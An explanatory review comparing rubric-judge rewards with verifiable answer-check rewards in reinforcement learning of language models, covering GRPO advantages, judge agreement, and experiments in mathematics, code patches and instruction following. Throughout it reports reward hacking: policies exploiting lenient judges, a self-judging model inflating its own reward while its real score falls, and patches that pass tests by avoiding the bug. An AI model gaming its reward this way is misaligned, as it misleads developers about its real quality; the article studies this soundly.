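# Rubric rewards compared with verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

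## Verifiable rewards, rubric rewards and how to compare them

Verifiable rewards and rubric rewards are two ways of scoring a large language model's responses during reinforcement learning. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, by comparing it with an answer key or by running code against tests. A rubric reward comes from a second language model, which marks the response against a written list of criteria. Verifiable rewards brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but they work only where a program can check the answer. Much of what people ask of language models, such as medical advice or an essay, has no answer key. Rubrics can be used to train on those tasks too, and researchers have been trying to establish how much of the earlier gains rubrics can reproduce.

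### What reinforcement learning changes in a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Pre-training sets those probabilities by having the model predict existing text, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts them using example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses instead. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and each complete response is called a rollout. Some procedure gives each rollout a number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts slightly more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts slightly less. This process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

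The method can therefore only strengthen behavior that the policy already produces sometimes. It also strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, whether or not the developers meant to reward it. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its training reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to give any response one overall quality score. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the drawbacks: developers must collect many comparisons, they lose control over the individual criteria, and the network can learn to reward superficial features such as length and formatting.

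### The answer check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training models after pre-training. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the correct answer. For a programming problem, it runs the code on unit tests, small cases with known correct outputs. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is called an outcome reward because it does not depend on the reasoning before the answer.

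*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the historical example of training with verifiable rewards. Its researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic without supervised fine-tuning first. The model received one reward for correctness and another, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning and answer inside designated tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The average accuracy of a single response on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

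The evidence for code is harder to interpret. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, R1-Zero solved 50.0%, the finished DeepSeek-R1 65.9% and DeepSeek-V3 36.2%. The gap of almost 30 points between R1 and V3 shows how good the finished model was, but it does not measure how much the answer check contributed. R1 also had supervised training between its stages of reinforcement learning, and V3 is a sibling model with its own fine-tuning rather than the base model R1 started from.

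DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in long training runs. It used them for general prompts, where it had no alternative, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Answer checks also make mistakes. A program that compares strings can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In measurements collected by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics were almost always right when they accepted an answer (a precision of at least 0.99), but they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58%. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and pass faulty programs. As *PAPO* (2026) observes, a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess at the right number earn the same reward, and better string comparison cannot change this. A solution with the right answer but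 wrong reasoning (an unsound correct solution) counts as a full success.

### The rubric reward

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to make marking consistent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in natural language and divided into independent units that can be checked separately. In reinforcement learning, the criteria usually belong to a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. The judge, another language model, then decides whether the response meets each criterion.

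The usual way to turn those verdicts into a reward is a weighted sum. In the form that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives,

$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $i$ applies to the response and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight, which is positive for desired features and negative for errors. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, so a response with every desired feature and no errors scores 1. Clipping raises negative scores to 0.

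Suppose the prompt is about a baby with a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to seek emergency care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for mentioning fluids, and subtracts 4 for recommending an unsafe drug. A response that explains the emergency signs, mentions fluids and recommends the drug scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. A response that only asks the baby's age also scores 0.3, although no doctor would consider the two equally good.

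Gunjal and colleagues phrase the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so all the weights are positive and the denominator is the sum of the weights. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge.

A verifiable reward is formally a special case of this formula. If a rubric has a single criterion, "the final answer matches the key", with a weight of 1, the formula returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues make this point in a formal remark and conclude that rubric rewards generalize RLVR. The remark is correct, but it concerns notation. The formula defines $s_i$ as whether the response meets the criterion, but in training the judge supplies these scores, and the algebra holds even if those scores are random.

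Measurements of how reliably judges apply criteria vary considerably. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two authors marked 664 rubric items from training by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 89.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two capable commercial models as judges of research reports. They agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. For the best of the three systems that had written the reports, kappa on the most important criteria fell to 0.31. This is worrying for training because a policy that improves moves toward the kind of response on which these judges agreed least.

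Rule-based answer checks mostly err by rejecting good answers, whereas Gupta and Joshi report that rubric judges mostly err by accepting bad ones. In science, a weak judge in their study marked 19.8% of unmet criteria as met and 4.4% of met criteria as unmet. The difference matters because a false rejection only withholds a reward the policy had earned, but a false acceptance rewards a bad answer, and training will produce more such answers if the policy can work out what triggers the acceptance.

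### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the experiments on both kinds of reward use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The result is the advantage:

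$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more probable, a negative one makes every token less probable, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push.

On a hard problem, all four rollouts in a group might end with a wrong final answer. An answer check would give each of them 0, but a judge with a rubric might give them 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, because some got further than others.

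| Rollout | Final answer | Answer check | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 2 | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.28 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.39 |

With the answer check, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so implementations set the advantages to 0. The reward then contributes nothing to the policy update for this prompt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that other terms in the optimizer need not vanish. GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With the rubric, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.18, if one divides by the group size as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The fourth rollout lies 0.25 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.25/0.18, or about 1.39.

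The rubric has produced an update that makes two wrong responses more probable, which may be the right update. If the fourth rollout set up the problem properly and made an arithmetic mistake only in the last line, more rollouts like it will make a correct one more likely. If it merely looked more like a good solution, the policy is learning to write responses that look good, and the formula doesn't distinguish this case from the first.

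The formula also discards information about how good the group was overall. Rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 give the same four advantages as those in the table, so a judge's small and possibly accidental preferences among nearly equal answers can produce a full-size update. The rubric gives the best of four wrong rollouts an advantage of +1.39, about four fifths of the +1.73 that the answer check gives the only correct rollout in a group of four. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a related distortion for answer checks, in which dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

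*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong "silent groups". They are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ rollouts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is 43% for $p = 0.1$ and eight rollouts. For $p = 0.01$, even with sixteen rollouts, 85% of groups are silent. The answer check therefore gives the least signal on the problems from which the policy has most to learn. Silent groups also become common once the policy gets most problems right every time. In a run that *PAPO* reports, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy stopped rising at about the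 same time.

One remedy is to keep the answer check but change the sampling. *DAPO* (2025) draws extra prompts and discards those whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full. This requires additional rollouts and cannot help with problems the policy never solves, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the dead zone.

The other remedy is a denser reward, which takes many values instead of two and so seldom ties. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested how much density helps by itself. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries so that a search system would find a passage containing the answer, and they changed only the reward. Under a hit-or-miss reward, 6.5% of groups had any spread in their scores. A graded measure of the search results raised that to 41.4%, and adding a rubric drawn from experts' judgments raised it to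 about 44%. The graded measure produced most of the increase in spread but barely improved the search. The right passage appeared among the top three results for 71.94% of questions, against 71.91% with no rewriting. With the rubric the figure was 74.0%, and two judges not used in training also rated the resulting answers higher. The gain is small and comes from one dataset. Still, it illustrates that a denser reward gives the policy updates where it would otherwise get none, but that whether they help depends on what the criteria measure.

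### What a fair comparison requires

Testing whether rubric rewards reproduce the gains of verifiable rewards requires training two copies of the same starting model on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and the same amount of computation, and varying only the reward. Otherwise, as in the DeepSeek figures for code, the difference between the two models also reflects everything else that differed in their training. Computation is the hardest condition to hold equal, because an answer check takes almost none, while a judge has to read every rollout, sometimes once per criterion. Two runs with the same number of training steps can therefore use quite different amounts of computation, so a paper should state whether it matched training steps or total computation.

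The final test must also be independent of the judge that gave the training rewards, because a policy that has learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses will keep scoring well with that judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that rubric training on medical prompts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on prompt-specific criteria of the kind used in training, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training had not used. *Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini both to give the training rewards and to judge the medical test, which weakens that test even though its criteria came from physicians.

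In mathematics, an answer key allows models to be tested without relying on the judge. The test is not perfectly neutral, because it resembles the verifiable reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting answers can shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by as much as 10 points. Some of the gain from training against an answer check may therefore come from learning to present answers in the form the checker expects.

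Training can draw out abilities that a model already has, so some gains would appear with almost any reward. In a case that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised one mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports large gains for another model even when strings of random tokens replaced the questions. A comparison therefore needs a control arm with random rewards, and preferably another that rewards only the format. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using more than one family of models and test problems newer than the models. The literature falls short on the first recommendation, as 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

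The recovered share puts the result of such an experiment in one number. It is the gain from rubric training divided by the gain from verifiable-reward training, from the same starting model on the same test:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after rubric training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after verifiable-reward training} - \text{starting score}}$$

If training with the answer check raises a model's score from 40% to 60% and training with the rubric raises it from 40% to 55%, the recovered share is 15/20, or 0.75. The share can exceed 1, and it is negative if rubric training lowers the score. When the gain from training with the answer check is only a point or two, the share means very little, because ordinary variation between runs can double it or change its sign.

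The recovered share also needs to be reported alongside the control. The random rewards just mentioned had a recovered share of 0.74, although they carried no information about correctness. Suppose a rubric had gained 25 points on the same test. It would have added only 3.6 of the 7.7 points that correct rewards added beyond random ones, less than half, even though its recovered share would have been 0.86.

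Most of these scores are averages over single attempts, written Pass@1. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.1 on each independent attempt, its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@16 is 81%. Reporting both helps to separate two kinds of improvement. If Pass@1 rises and Pass@N does not change, the policy has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If Pass@N rises at a large N, the policy is solving problems it almost never solved before. Pass@1 can also stay level or rise while a model loses problems it used to solve. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which this happened to models trained on their own majority answers, which lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%.

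The recovered share and Pass@N describe gains on the kind of task the policy trained on. Transfer, meaning the effect of training on other kinds of task, needs a separate test for both rewards. For example, a model that learns mathematics from an answer check might write better or worse essays as a result. Resistance to reward hacking can be tested by tracking the training reward and an independent measure during training, since a policy can score well on the training reward while the independent measure falls, as the medical model did. Mathematics and code are a natural place to begin because an answer key or a test suite can serve as the independent measure for both rewards.

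## A rubric judge in place of the answer check in mathematics and code

The most direct comparison uses problems that have an answer key but withholds the key from the judge. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) did this with competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, separately with an answer check, a judge without a rubric and a judge with one.

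### A checklist of known mistakes

Most rubrics list what a good response to one prompt should contain. Sanders and colleagues instead made one long list of mistakes for the whole subject. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,600 problems with worked solutions, had it attempt more problems, and collected about 200 solutions with wrong final answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared these with the problems and their correct solutions, and described the errors that could explain each wrong answer.

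Each error became a checklist item with a description of fewer than 25 words, a keyword, and one or more explanations of how to recognize the error in a new solution. Such lists grow long. In a preliminary experiment, solutions to 476 mathematics problems yielded 250 items under 169 keywords. The keywords spare the judge from comparing every solution with every item. The judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, first reads the full list of keywords and picks those relevant to the solution. For a geometry problem, it might pick "similar triangles" and leave out "integration by parts". It then reads only the items under the chosen keywords and decides whether any of them applies. A single match makes the reward zero:

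$$R = \prod_{i \in K} (1 - s_i)$$

Here $K$ is the set of items under the chosen keywords, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds error $i$ in the solution and 0 otherwise. Unlike the usual weighted sum, this product gives no partial credit, so whole groups can still give no training signal, as with an answer check. The experiment therefore tests whether a checklist makes a judge more accurate, but not whether a denser reward would help.

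The product also makes the judge strict. Suppose the judge compares a correct solution with ten items and has a 5% chance of wrongly finding each error. If these mistakes are independent, the solution passes only 60% of the time. The preliminary experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1, shows the same tendency. The checklist raised the share of wrong solutions the judge caught from 16% to 61%, but the published figures imply that it lowered the share of correct solutions the judge accepted from about 92% to 56%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, rose only from 53.8% to 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The judge flagged only 43% of even the wrong solutions from which Claude had extracted the items.

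This doesn't necessarily make the checklist a bad reward. False acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, and the plain judge accepted 84% of the wrong solutions.

### How much of the gain the judge recovered

Sanders and colleagues used 1,400 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of high school and competition problems, for reinforcement learning and tested on 340 others. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 10.5% with the plain judge, 15.2% with the rubric judge, and 16.1% with the answer check. The plain judge therefore recovered about 47% of the answer check's gain (5.0 of 10.6 points), and the rubric judge about 92% (9.7 points).

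The 92% is very uncertain. On 340 problems, the difference between 15.2% and 16.1% is about three problems. Treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from 6.4 points in favor of answer matching to 4.6 points in favor of the rubric. Even with the answer check's own gain fixed at 10.6 points, the rubric could have recovered anywhere from about 40% to 140% of it. The rubric judge's lead over the plain judge, about 16 problems, is larger but still slightly under two standard errors. A problem-by-problem comparison might narrow these ranges, but the paper does not include one.

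Sanders and colleagues also tested the policy every ten steps and reported each run's highest score, which favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates more. Choosing the best checkpoint requires the answer key that the judge was supposed to make unnecessary. The paper claims that the rubric needs less than 20% as many correct answers as the answer check. That figure compares the 200 problems used to build the checklist with the 1,400 used in training, and leaves out the 340 test problems and the 1,600 worked solutions from the fine-tuning stage.

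Sanders and colleagues write in the caption to their results that the rubric reward beat verifiable rewards in mathematics, but it scored lower in the table. The caption probably refers to a run in an appendix, where they added a penalty for very short responses. The penalty raised the rubric run's best accuracy by 4.7 points to 19.9%, which is 3.8 points above answer matching. But the answer-matching run had no such penalty, and they say a sharp drop in response length may have held training back, so a fair comparison would add the penalty to both runs.

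The experiment also had no arm with random rewards, which is a serious gap for a Qwen model. It is therefore unclear how much of the plain judge's 47% came from information about correctness.

### Judges without a rubric

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, included the random-reward control. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems and varied only the reward. Their judge received the problem and the response, without a rubric, and returned the probability that the final answer was correct as the reward.

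They compared two ways of obtaining that probability from the same 27-billion-parameter model. The ordinary way uses the probability that the model writes the option "correct" as its next token. The other uses a version of the model with an additional output layer trained for making decisions. For both, they asked the question with the options in either order, averaged the results and adjusted them using 1,024 labeled responses from other models. The adjustment is meant to calibrate the probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers rated 0.8 are correct.

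| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | 14% |
| Judge, next-token probability | 75.5% | 71% |
| Judge, trained decision layer | 76.8% | 98% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 100% |

The random reward gained only 0.65 points, so most of the improvement under the judges came from the information in their rewards. The difference between the better judge and the answer key has a 95% interval from −1.75 to +1.50 points. Since the key gained 4.75 points, the judge could have recovered anywhere from 63% to 132% of that gain, a wide range, though narrower than in the NuminaMath experiment. The difference between the two judges is within the noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each reward once, and they work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision layer.

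The judge did less well on hard problems. Another experiment used only the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward now also gave partial credit for how far a solution got before its first error. After 50 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had risen to 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, so the judge achieved about 61% of the answer key's gain. With only one run of each, the 1.2-point gap could be due to chance, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the judge, at 19.6% against 23.0% over the last ten steps.

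The smaller gap between rewards for correct and wrong answers may explain this result. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas an answer key would have given 1 and 0. The variant of GRPO in this experiment does not divide by the standard deviation, so the smaller gap meant a weaker push toward correct answers. The judge had also become overconfident, estimating the average chance of a correct answer at 28% when the true rate was 17%. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated it on problems of mixed difficulty, where correct answers are more common.

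A judge far larger than the policy could solve many of the problems itself. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by using a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the judge. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers are combined by arithmetic to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only a few sums, which is less work than searching for one. With the best of four judge prompts, training gained about 20% over the baseline, as it did with a program that checked the arithmetic. With the other three prompts, which were less explicit, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward stopped tracking true performance. Success therefore depended on the wording of the prompt, and Simonds and colleagues needed the program to find out which wording worked.

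On harder integration problems, GPT-4o judged a policy that already outscored it, 50% to 42%, and the policy still improved to 67%. That experiment did not include a comparison model trained with an answer check. A judge can fail completely in less favorable conditions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts about grade-school problems, with written reasoning suppressed. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

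### Software patches

There is a gap in the evidence on code because running the tests for real software takes a lot of resources, although unit tests check what a program does and so should make the comparison easier than in mathematics. Sanders and colleagues repeated their experiment on SWE-Bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. A model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it. Their starting model solved none of the 80 validation problems. With the plain judge it still solved none, and with the rubric judge it solved two (2.5%). The share of usable patches, those that were not empty and caused no execution error, rose from 0% to 2.5% with the plain judge and to 20% with the rubric judge.

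The increase in usable patches is large enough to suggest that the rubric taught the model something, perhaps mostly how to produce a valid patch. But the researchers did not train a comparison model on test execution because of its cost, so these results cannot show how much of the gain from test-based training the rubric recovers, or whether it is a good substitute for tests.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, looked for a cheaper way to assess patches. A rubric written from the description of an issue alone tends to be vague, with criteria such as whether the patch changes the right part of the code. Their rubric writer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as an agent, can search the project, open files and run commands before it writes anything. It can then name the particular class or method that needs to change. It produces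 criteria of four kinds:

- whether the edits are small and in the right place;
- whether the patch meets the requirements in the issue;
- whether it avoids cheating, for example by weakening existing tests;
- whether the changed code should behave properly when it runs.

A judge, GPT-5, applies these criteria, weighted from 1 to 3, to the text of the patch without running it.

The researchers compared these scores with the results of the benchmark's own tests, which were hidden from the agent. When a patch that passed the tests was randomly paired with one that failed, the passing patch scored higher about 89% of the time (an area under the ROC curve of 0.886). The researchers then used the rubric to choose the best of 16 patches for each of 500 issues. With patches from Qwen3-32B, the chosen patches solved 40.6% of issues, compared with 22.6% for random choice and 51.4% for choice using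 the benchmark's tests. The rubric therefore achieved about 62% of the gain over random choice that the benchmark's tests achieved, while tests written by the same Claude model achieved 38%. For patches from a stronger coding model, the figures were 56% for the rubric and 36% for the written tests. Removing access to the project lowered the rubric's results by 4.0 points for the first model and 1.4 for the second.

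Some disagreements between the rubrics and the tests revealed flaws in the patches. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure with a small inset plot. A patch prevented the crash by giving the inset a size of zero. It passed the tests, but the saved figure no longer left proper room for the inset, and the patch failed criteria about the inset's position and size. Other criteria were unreasonable. When patches passed the tests but failed rubric criteria, GPT-5 classified 54% of the criterion failures as pointing to a substantive problem and 46% as unhelpful, often because the criterion required one particular fix. These proportions are only a rough guide because another model made the classification. In training, an overly specific criterion would penalize correct patches that took a different approach.

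Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose among finished patches. They left reinforcement learning to future work and named reward hacking as one of the difficulties. A reward model's success at choosing among finished attempts is weak evidence that it will work in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models on the same kind of task. They raised an agent's score by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to choose among finished attempts, but when used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

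The proposed explanation is that choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, while training also uses the scores of all the others. The reward model that failed was worse overall at separating successful from unsuccessful attempts, and its calibration error was three times as large. Encouragingly, the agentic rubrics separate passing from failing patches well, but failing patches often still scored around 0.4 or 0.5. It is unknown whether a policy would learn to fix the remaining faults or to earn points on the easy criteria.

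Reward models provide better evidence that training can work without running tests at every step. Shum and colleagues report that training with their final reward model led to 3 percentage points more issues solved than reinforcement learning with rewards from running tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) replaces unit tests with a reward model on shorter programming problems. Averaged over the paper's benchmarks, this reward model beat test-based rewards by 0.64 to 2.18 points, depending on the model and on which of two synthetic datasets supplied the problems. Two other reward models in the same paper did not beat the tests.

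These results do not extend directly to rubrics. Both successful reward models were trained on solutions that tests had already sorted into right and wrong, so they still depend on tests. The code experiments in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* use rubrics, but as a supplement to unit tests.

### Instructions that a program can check

The most informative comparison comes from a simpler task, following instructions that a short program can check, such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts, covers 25 types of requirement. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a Cohere model, on about 56,000 prompts with the same types of requirement. They trained one version with rewards from the checking programs. For the others, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no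 questions, usually five to eight, and a judge answered them one by one. The reward was based on the share answered yes.

The model scored 73.89% on IFEval before training. After 500 steps, it reached 84.20% with a 20-billion-parameter judge, 85.00% with a 120-billion-parameter judge and 88.92% with the programs. The judges therefore produced 69% and 74% of the gain that the programs did. The programs had an advantage because IFEval uses the same kinds of check as their training reward. But the training was meant to teach the model to meet the requirements being checked, so the larger judge's remaining gap of about 4 points is a real shortfall.

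To separate the two possible causes of the shortfall, a poor checklist and a mistaken judge, Dash and colleagues also varied the source of the checklist and the size of the judge in shorter runs of 200 steps. One set of runs used the true requirements stored with each prompt, so any remaining errors came from the judge. The programs reached 87.20% in these runs, and the recovered shares below are relative to that result.

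| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.07% (9%) | 80.97% (53%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41% (64%) | 84.00% (76%) |
| The true requirements | 85.90% (90%) | 86.58% (95%) |

With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the larger judge fell 3.2 points short of the programs. Giving it the true requirements recovered 2.6 of those points, so most of the loss came from flaws in the checklists and little from the judge's errors in applying them. A good judge matters too. When the untrained policy served as a fixed judge with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training left the score at 73.83%.

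A checklist reward also has to be better than simply asking the judge whether the whole response is correct. Dash and colleagues analyze this as a trade between noise and bias. If the judge's errors on $K$ questions are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most $1/(4K)$. But averaging gives credit to a response that meets some requirements and fails others, which a strict pass-or-fail standard would score 0. For such a response, they show that the checklist gives an update closer to the ideal one if

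$$(1 - q' + \alpha' \Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here $\Delta$ is the share of requirements that the failed response meets. The judge rejects a failed response with probability $q$ when it assesses the response as a whole, and rejects an unmet requirement with probability $q'$ when it assesses that requirement on its own. The parameter $\alpha'$ measures how well the judge tells met requirements from unmet ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. The left side is the expected squared error of the checklist score, and the right side is the expected squared error of a single verdict.

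The smaller judge had measured values of $q = 0.662$, $q' = 0.717$ and $\alpha' = 0.590$. With six questions, if a failed response meets two requirements, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.34, so the checklist is better. If it meets four, the left side rises to 0.50 and the single verdict is better. Partial credit is therefore least accurate for near misses, which become more common as the policy improves.

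With the smaller judge, training reached 84.20% using the checklist and 80.80% using a single verdict. With the larger judge, the two methods did about equally well, at 85.00% and 85.58%. This fits the idea that splitting up a judgment mainly reduces noise, and that a more capable judge has less noise to reduce. It also suggests that a better judge alone could produce some of the gains credited to rubrics. With the larger judge, the checklist did have an advantage on mathematics, which was not part of the training. The policy scored 90.2% on MATH500 after checklist training, 88.0% after training on single verdicts and 87.8% after training on the programs.

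Some of the judges' errors are predictable. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well programs and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, could pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the difference concerned length, format or keywords, the programs were right 60.6% of the time and the model 31.5%. The model's rate is below chance, presumably because ties count as errors. It did especially badly on length and keywords, which require counting. On style and content, the model was right 48.1% of the time and the programs 13.2%. Checklists for ordinary prompts mix both kinds of requirement, so a reward that relies on a judge alone is less accurate than it could be on the requirements that a few lines of code can check.

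Judges of this kind also need to stay separate from the policy. Dash and colleagues used one model to write the responses and judge them, so training changed the judge as well as the writer. The model could then raise its reward by judging more leniently, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They prevented the collapse by also training the model on judgments with known answers, adding examples from its own recent responses, and penalizing it for saying yes too readily. With all of these measures, its score rose about 3 points to 77.0% after 100 steps, but the method still required a supply of correctly labeled judgments.

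## Grading the whole solution instead of the final answer in mathematics

A judge that tries to reproduce an answer check's verdict can at best match it. A rubric could in principle do better, because it can lower the score of a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested whether marking down such solutions trains a better model.

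In one problem, a point goes through rounds of three moves: a reflection in the x-axis, a shift up by 2 and a reflection in the y-axis. After six rounds the point lies at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. A model trained with a check on the final answer undid only one move per round, or six moves instead of eighteen. This reversed two rounds instead of six and gave the answer (−7, −1). The answer is correct only because any two rounds return a point to where it began, a fact that appears nowhere in the solution.

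### Six kinds of unsound correct solution

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of such errors from 680 solutions to 170 problems, and four doctoral students with training in mathematics revised it. It has six types:

- *inductive overgeneralization*: the solution tests a few small cases and declares a general rule;
- *outcome irrelevance*: the solution contains a slip that doesn't affect the answer, or two slips that cancel;
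- *neglected preconditions*: the solution divides by a variable, for example, without ruling out zero;
- *unverified assumptions*: the solution takes for granted, say, that a maximum occurs when all variables are equal;
- *numerical coincidence*: an invalid method happens to give the right number;
- *miracle steps*: the work breaks down and the right answer appears anyway.

In one miracle step, the model's equation gave x = −827, but the next line stated the correct answer, x = 73. This is a much worse fault than omitting a remark about zero, for which an examiner might deduct a point, but either fault makes a solution unsound in this study.

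Yuan and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized some of these answers, so they asked it 64 times per problem for an answer without any reasoning. The right answer was among the guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and for 63% of the problems with other types of error. The difference fits their suspicion, but 63% is also high, since 64 guesses will often include the right answer when it is a small whole number. They acknowledge that their evidence for memorization is indirect because they had no access to the training data.

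Stronger models have the same fault outside mathematics. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that on difficult science benchmarks, models often find the answer by enumeration, guessing or checking a candidate answer, without a valid derivation.

### Teaching a small judge to mark solutions

Yuan and colleagues built their rubric reward in three stages, the first of which was to have Gemini write a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem. The instructions ruled out vague criteria such as "rigor" and criteria tied to one method. For a proof that four points form a square, the model scheme gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the properties it needs and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A solution can use side lengths or diagonals, but showing only that the four sides are equal does not earn full marks, because the figure could be a rhombus that is not a square.

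In the second stage, Gemini marked sample solutions against these schemes, giving each a whole number from 0 to 10. The third stage trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the marks, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

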